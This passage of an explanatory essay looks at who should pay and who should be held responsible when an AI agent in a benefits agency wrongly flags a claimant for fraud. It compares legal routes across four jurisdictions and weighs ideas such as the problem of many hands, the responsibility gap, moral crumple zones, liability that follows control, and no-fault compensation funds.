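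She should keep receipts for the late fees and the move, and claim them separately from the arrears. Otherwise, agencies may treat the matter as closed once they have restored the benefit. Those who do get compensation often get little, judging by HMRC's average payment of about £63 in the Child Benefit cases.

When a system has made the same mistake many times, a general review can help more people than lawsuits. Michigan's review led to $20.8 million in refunds, slightly more than the *Bauserman* settlement paid. The refunds began in 2017, more than six years before the settlement paid out, and reached people who had never appealed. But the review repaid only what the agency had wrongly collected, so people who had lost a home or gone bankrupt still needed the class action. An earlier federal lawsuit had also secured changes in the agency's practice, according to the Michigan Unemployment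 Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency might not have reviewed anything without pressure from a member of Congress, auditors and the courts.

### Main routes in four legal systems

The table covers the mother and the cleaning firm. Details vary between US states and between EU countries.

| Place | Claimant | Defendant | Legal route | Main obstacle |
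|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Mother | Federal agency | Benefits appeal for arrears; Federal Tort Claims Act for other losses | Immunity for policy judgments; benefit laws that leave out damages |
| US | Mother | State agency | Benefits appeal; state constitutional claim, as in Michigan | Many states don't allow such claims; short deadlines |
| US | Mother | City | Appeal; Section 1983 claim for damages | Proving that a policy or custom caused the violation |
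| US | Firm | Any public body | Contract claim, often with interest | Recovering profit lost on other work |
| US | Mother | State or city official | Section 1983 claim | Qualified immunity |
| US | Either | Vendor | Negligence; Section 1983 if it acted for the state | Purely financial loss; proving the vendor's role |
| UK | Mother | Agency | Tribunal for arrears; human rights or data protection claim for other losses | Usually no duty of care in negligence |
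| UK | Firm | Agency | Debt claim with statutory interest | Recovering profit lost on other work |
| UK | Either | Official | Misfeasance in public office | Proving bad faith |
| UK | Either | Vendor | Negligence | Purely financial loss |
| EU | Mother | Agency | National appeal; GDPR or state liability claim | Proving a breach of duty and that it caused the loss |
| EU | Firm | Agency | Contract claim with late-payment interest | No GDPR claim if it is a company |
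| EU | Either | Official | National law | The state often answers in the official's place |
| EU | Mother | Vendor | GDPR; product liability for a diagnosed illness | Lost payments don't count as product damage |
| EU | Firm | Vendor | National negligence law | Purely financial loss in many countries; no product liability claim for companies |
| Australia | Mother | Agency | Tribunal for arrears; defective administration scheme | Scheme payments are discretionary |
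| Australia | Firm | Agency | Contract claim | Recovering profit lost on other work |
| Australia | Either | Official | Misfeasance in public office | Proving bad faith |
| Australia | Either | Vendor | Negligence | Purely financial loss |

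## How responsibility should be assigned

Under current law, the mother will usually get her $3,300 in arrears but struggle to recover the other $2,000, although she did nothing wrong. People who think someone else should bear that loss disagree about who, partly because they disagree about why systems like this fail. Three explanations are common, and each fits some wrong flags much better than others.

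### Many hands

Many people contributed to the mother's wrong flag. The vendor supplied a model that sometimes misreads payslips. IT staff connected it to the agency's documents, the benefits unit chose the threshold, a manager allowed five minutes per review, and an official approved the case file. Each can truthfully say that the others contributed too. The political theorist Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

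One common response is to blame the organization as a whole. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts that an organization may have to pay, but objects to holding only the organization responsible, because that treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally excused. The manager who cut the review time would be judged the same as the clerk who complained about it.

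Thompson would start by describing the failure more narrowly. Although no one person made the mother lose her home, someone approved a screen that let officials uphold a flag without opening the payslip. He also limits the excuse of ignorance. A competent manager should expect rushed staff to skip documents, and that is enough to hold the manager responsible, even without foreseeing this particular mistake.

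Agents probably make the problem of many hands worse because they cross departmental boundaries. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers customers' questions, which needs the IT, customer service and data units to cooperate. They call assigning responsibility for its parts a crucial challenge. But an agency that blames many hands is making an excuse if one official had the evidence, the time and the authority to check and didn't.

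### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. He holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they have control, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. An ordinary machine's manual describes what it will do, so the operator has control and is responsible for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that changes its own rules during use has no complete manual, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that neither can justly be blamed.

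One of Matthias's examples resembles a wrong flag. A program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images almost never misses a cancer, but in exchange it wrongly diagnoses more healthy people. Matthias thinks the programmer can't justly be blamed for those errors if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand.

The argument partly fits the misread payslip, because nobody could have predicted that the agent would misread that particular one. But the agency could have tested the agent on a thousand old payslips and counted the mistakes. Deciding to stop people's benefits while knowing the agent's error rate, or without finding it out, is an ordinary human choice. The language model inside an agent also usually stays the same between releases, unlike the self-adjusting elevators in another of Matthias's examples, though an agent that keeps notes on past cases may behave differently over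 time.

Matthias considers having an expert verify each diagnosis made by a cancer program, but rejects the idea because the program is meant for places that have no expert. A benefits agency does have people who can read a payslip. So there is a responsibility gap for the individual error, but mostly not for the decision to rely on the agent.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the person nearest the system protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

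Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full, and shut off the backup pumps. Early news reports blamed human error, but it later emerged that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. Elish says the operators did make the accident worse, but that they acted on wrong information inside a system other people had designed.

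An official who has five minutes to review a case file with the key page missing is in much the same position. Agents may add to the danger because, as Rystrøm and colleagues argue, responsibility for what an agent does shifts from single decisions to a continuing process, which makes outcomes harder to attribute. The official's click on "approve" may then be the only single decision in the log, so the official is blamed.

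The idea fits badly when the official could easily have caught the error. It also poorly describes who bears the financial loss. Courts rarely make officials pay for honest mistakes, so the mother bears the loss even if the official is blamed.

### Four cases

Any proposal for assigning responsibility should give sensible results in these four versions of her case:

- Her employer reports a monthly wage of $14,000 to the tax authority instead of $1,400. The agent copies the figure correctly, and her benefit stops.
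- The employer's figure is right, but the agent misreads the payslip. The official follows the agency's procedure, which doesn't include opening it.
- The agent misreads the payslip. The official has thirty minutes and instructions to open it, but approves the flag after twenty seconds.
- The agent correctly flags that someone has changed the bank account for her benefit. An official dismisses the flag, and a thief collects three months of payments.

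### Should the agency always pay?

The simplest proposal is that the agency pays for the losses, whoever was at fault. The mother knows which agency stopped her benefit, and it can afford $2,000. She doesn't have to find out whether her employer, the model or the official made the mistake, which she probably couldn't do anyway. The agency also chose the system and keeps whatever it saves.

Having to pay for the losses it causes also gives the agency a reason to be careful. Suppose a British council can spend £50 on an extra check before it stops a payment, and a wrongful stop costs the recipient £300 in late fees and borrowing. The check is worth making if it prevents that loss in one case in four, which saves £75 on average, but not if it prevents the loss in only one case in ten, which saves £30. A council that never pays for the loss has no financial reason to make the check in either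 situation.

There is also a middle rule, under which the council pays only if it was careless, meaning that it skipped a check worth making.

| Rule | Check that prevents the loss in one case in four | Check that prevents it in one case in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Council always pays | Council makes the check | Council skips it and pays £30 per case on average |
| Council pays only if careless | Council makes the check | Council skips it; recipients bear the £30 |
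| Council never pays | Council skips it; recipients bear £75 | Council skips it; recipients bear the £30 |

If courts can tell which checks were worth making, the first two rules lead to the same checks. They differ in who bears the losses that were too expensive to prevent. Under the carelessness rule, one recipient in ten loses £300 so that the council can save £50 on every case. The council may be right not to spend the money, but it is hard to see why that recipient should bear the loss.

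The choice of rule can also affect whether a council runs the system at all. Suppose each flag in the second column is worth £20 to the council after its costs. A council that has to cover the £30 average loss will switch the system off, but one that pays only for carelessness will keep running a system that does more harm than good.

The main objection is that public bodies don't respond to money the way companies do. Taxpayers fund the compensation, which may not come from the budget of the unit that made the mistake. The US government, for example, pays most court judgments against it from a central fund, so the manager who set the five-minute limit may not have to pay anything from their own budget. Charging the unit's own budget would help, but a unit short of money may cut reviewers.

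The incentive also weakens if people don't claim. The better check saves the council £75 per case only if everyone who suffers the loss gets paid. If fewer than two-thirds of them do, the council's compensation bill falls below £50 per case and skipping the check becomes cheaper. HMRC had compensated only about one in 280 of the eligible families whose Child Benefit it stopped. An agency should therefore add a fixed sum automatically whenever it restores a wrongly stopped payment, and let people with larger losses claim more. It could reduce the sum if the person caused the error, for instance by sending someone else's payslip.

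An agency that automatically has to pay whenever it admits a mistake has a reason to admit fewer, so a tribunal or other independent body should make the final decision on whether the stop was wrong.

### Should the official or the vendor pay?

The official in the twenty-second case was the last person who could have prevented the harm and had everything needed to do so. If that official faces no consequences, colleagues who do open the documents will notice. This is a good argument, and the best one, for making officials answer for careless approvals.

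Making clerks pay would do little to compensate the mother, since few could afford $2,000 for each mistake. It would also do nothing about the employer's wrong figure or a procedure that never called for the payslip. Elish raises a more serious objection. The clerk's approval is easy to find but the manager's decision about workload isn't, so a rule aimed at careless officials will also penalize officials who never had a fair chance to be careful. Fear of blame may also make officials defer to the system more, if they expect trouble only for dismissing flags.

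Vendors are better placed to prevent misreadings. Only the vendor, or the company that supplies its model, can correct the model, and one correction protects every agency that uses it. But it is hard to decide what counts as a defect in a product that is known to make mistakes. If the agent reads 998 payslips in 1,000 correctly, and the vendor promised that accuracy in the contract, then misreading the mother's payslip is one of the two errors per 1,000 that the agency agreed to accept.

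A contract can settle this by setting a maximum error rate, to be measured on the agency's own documents. Suppose the contract allows 20 misread payslips in 10,000 and a test finds 50. The vendor should then reimburse 60% of what the agency pays out for misreadings, because 30 of the 50 exceed the limit. The agency bears the rest because it agreed to that limit. The vendor owes nothing for the employer's wrong figure, which the agent copied correctly, or for the stolen benefit, which the agent flagged.

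### Should liability follow control?

Liability could follow control over each step, rather than fall on one party chosen in advance. Kolt (2025) develops the most careful version of this idea in *Governing AI Agents*, using the economics of delegation and the law of agency. In law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, as a lawyer does for a client. A principal has the same difficulties with an AI agent as with a human one. The agent may have information the principal lacks, its authority may be unclear, it may not serve the principal's interests, and it may pass work on to others.

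Kolt does not claim that the law of principal and agent applies directly to software, and warns that applying it naively would backfire. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. If courts treated AI agents the same way, a benefits agency could reduce its liability by removing the reviewing officials and letting the AI agent run unsupervised.

Kolt therefore suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The answer to the first question depends, for example, on who had the safety test results and who could alter the agent's design or operation. An agency that could no longer prevent the harm because it had dismissed its reviewers would still count as having been able to prevent it.

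Agency law is more useful on when liability should arise. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI would cover a government agency that bought an AI agent without testing it on payslips, or kept using it after its hit rate fell sharply. The *Restatement* limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits software as unpredictable as AI agents. That doubt matters less for wrong flags, because a government agency can foresee that some percentage of flags will be wrong, even if it doesn't know which ones.

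Agency law expects more of specialists, so an AI agent built to detect benefit fraud would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same job. Kolt warns that large developers might then avoid building specialized agents and leave the work to smaller companies with fewer resources to make them safe.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, criticizes the approach for relying heavily on the common law and leaving out civil law and other traditions. That criticism is fair to make of the doctrine, but asking who could have prevented a wrong flag makes as much sense in a civil law country such as Germany as in a common law jurisdiction such as Ohio.

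If responsibility follows control, the mother might have to pursue her employer, the vendor and the agency while each blamed the others, because each controlled part of what happened. She doesn't have the logs or the contract, so control is a poor basis for deciding who pays her. The agency has both, which makes control a good way to divide the cost among the parties after she has been paid.

### A no-fault compensation fund

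Matthias observes that society often spreads the cost of an accident through taxes or insurance when nobody is at fault. A fund could do the same for wrong flags. The mother would show that the agency wrongly stopped her benefit and how much she lost as a result, and the fund would pay her within weeks, even if nobody worked out which step had failed. The agency would also no longer judge its own mistakes.

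However, a fund weakens the reason to prevent wrong flags. Suppose ten councils share its cost equally, and one of them skips the better £50 check on 1,000 cases. That council saves £50,000 and causes £75,000 in losses, but it pays only £7,500 of those losses, so it gains £42,500. To prevent this, the fund has to charge each council for the losses that council causes. The arrangement is then the agency-pays rule with an independent body handling the claims, which may be the best way to run that rule.

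### Legal personhood for agents

A legal person can own property, make contracts and be sued. Companies are legal persons, so someone injured by a company can sue it without working out which employee was at fault. Kolt notes that some legal scholars are interested in holding AI agents directly accountable, at least under certain conditions. If the law required each agent to have insurance or its own funds, its victims would always have someone to sue. The idea is most appealing when the people behind an agent are hard to find, for instance because the company that ran it has dissolved.

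Pope Leo XIV warned scientists at the Vatican on October 30, 2026, that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked "obscuring human responsibility" and leaving people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Even a government department that many people find faceless has a head whom legislators can question, whereas an AI agent has nobody in that role unless the law separately names someone.

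Legal personhood for an AI agent is unnecessary in a government's fraud system, because people can already sue the benefits agency, and the agency won't disappear. Making the agent the defendant could also limit what victims receive, since it has only the money somebody gives it. If a council gave its agent £10,000 and the agent's wrong flags cost 100 people £300 each, they would get back only a third of their losses unless they could still sue the council, in which case the agent's personhood would have added nothing.

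### True flags that officials ignored

Most of these proposals were designed for people harmed by what a system did. An official who ignores a true flag causes harm by failing to act, and often only the government loses money, so no individual brings a claim. The stolen benefit is an exception, because the mother never received the money. The agency should therefore pay her again and try to recover the stolen payment from the thief.

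When deciding whether to blame an official for dismissing a flag that turned out to be right, the agency should consider what the official could see at the time. Suppose officials read the files properly and dismiss 1,000 weak flags, each with a 5% chance of being right. About 50 of those flags will turn out to be right. If the agency disciplines officials for those 50 dismissals, they can protect themselves only by upholding all 1,000 flags, and about 950 people who did nothing wrong will suffer.

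Some cases are still real failures. If the official dismissed the bank-account flag without opening it, the official is at fault, as with the twenty-second approval. If the flag sat unread in a queue of 10,000, the fault belongs to whoever decided how many flags the system would produce and how many people would read them. If the official read it and wanted to stop the payment but had no authority to, the fault belongs to whoever designed the job.

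Thompson's discussion of the September 11 attacks shows why it matters which of these happened. The official commission said its aim had "not been to assign individual blame", and attributed the government's failure to prevent the attacks partly to a "failure of imagination". Thompson objects that nobody can redesign an office on that basis. Richard Clarke, a counterterrorism adviser, complained that senior officials hadn't taken the threat seriously. He also said his office had less direct access to the president than under the previous administration. Thompson asks whether the officials neglected their duty or the organization was partly at fault, and argues that an investigation has to establish who did what even if it punishes no one. A fraud unit has an easier task than the commission did, because its log records who opened which flag and when.

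### One rule or three?

Paying the injured person, recovering the money from whoever caused the error, and disciplining individuals need different rules. If the mother has to prove fault to be paid, she gets nothing when nobody was careless. If the agency holds officials responsible for every loss it pays for, it will punish them for errors they couldn't have caught. Thompson gives another reason to separate payment from blame. When a large organization fails, the harm can exceed its members' combined wrongdoing. A clerk who is careless for twenty seconds can cause someone to lose a home, and no fair punishment for the carelessness would match that loss.

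*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides Matthias's responsibility gap into separate gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, the last of which concerns preventing harm. Paying the mother does not by itself close any of these gaps.

On these arguments, the four cases would come out like this:

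| Case | Who pays the mother | Who reimburses the agency | Whose conduct the agency should examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer reports the wrong wage | Agency | The employer, if careless | Whoever let one unchecked record stop a benefit |
| Agent misreads the payslip | Agency | The vendor, for errors above the agreed rate | Whoever approved a procedure that left out the payslip |
| Official approves without looking | Agency | The vendor, on the same terms; not the official unless they acted in bad faith | The official, once the agency has checked how colleagues do with the same workload |
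| Official ignores a true flag | Agency | The thief | The official if they didn't look; otherwise whoever set the workload or the limits of the job |

The first column is the same in every row because the mother's loss is the same whoever caused it. The recovery in the second column should cost little to administer. Arguing with a vendor over a single $2,000 claim would cost more than it recovers, so the agency should settle with the vendor once or twice a year using the measured error rate. When the wrong data came from another public body, recovery only moves public money around, but it can be worthwhile if the cost comes out of the budget of the office that can correct the records.

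The obvious risk of separating the three is that the agency pays promptly, avoids an embarrassing question and looks no further. Thompson proposes naming individuals in advance to monitor how the organization works and to change it, or recommend changes, when it goes wrong. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame, however many people contributed to the failure. HMRC had no one in this role for its Child Benefit checks.

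For a fraud system, this would be an official who answers for the error rate, the time allowed for each review and the queue of unread flags. He or she would need the power to stop the system and enough budget to hire reviewers. Without those, the agency would only have shifted the blame to a more senior official who also had little control over the errors.
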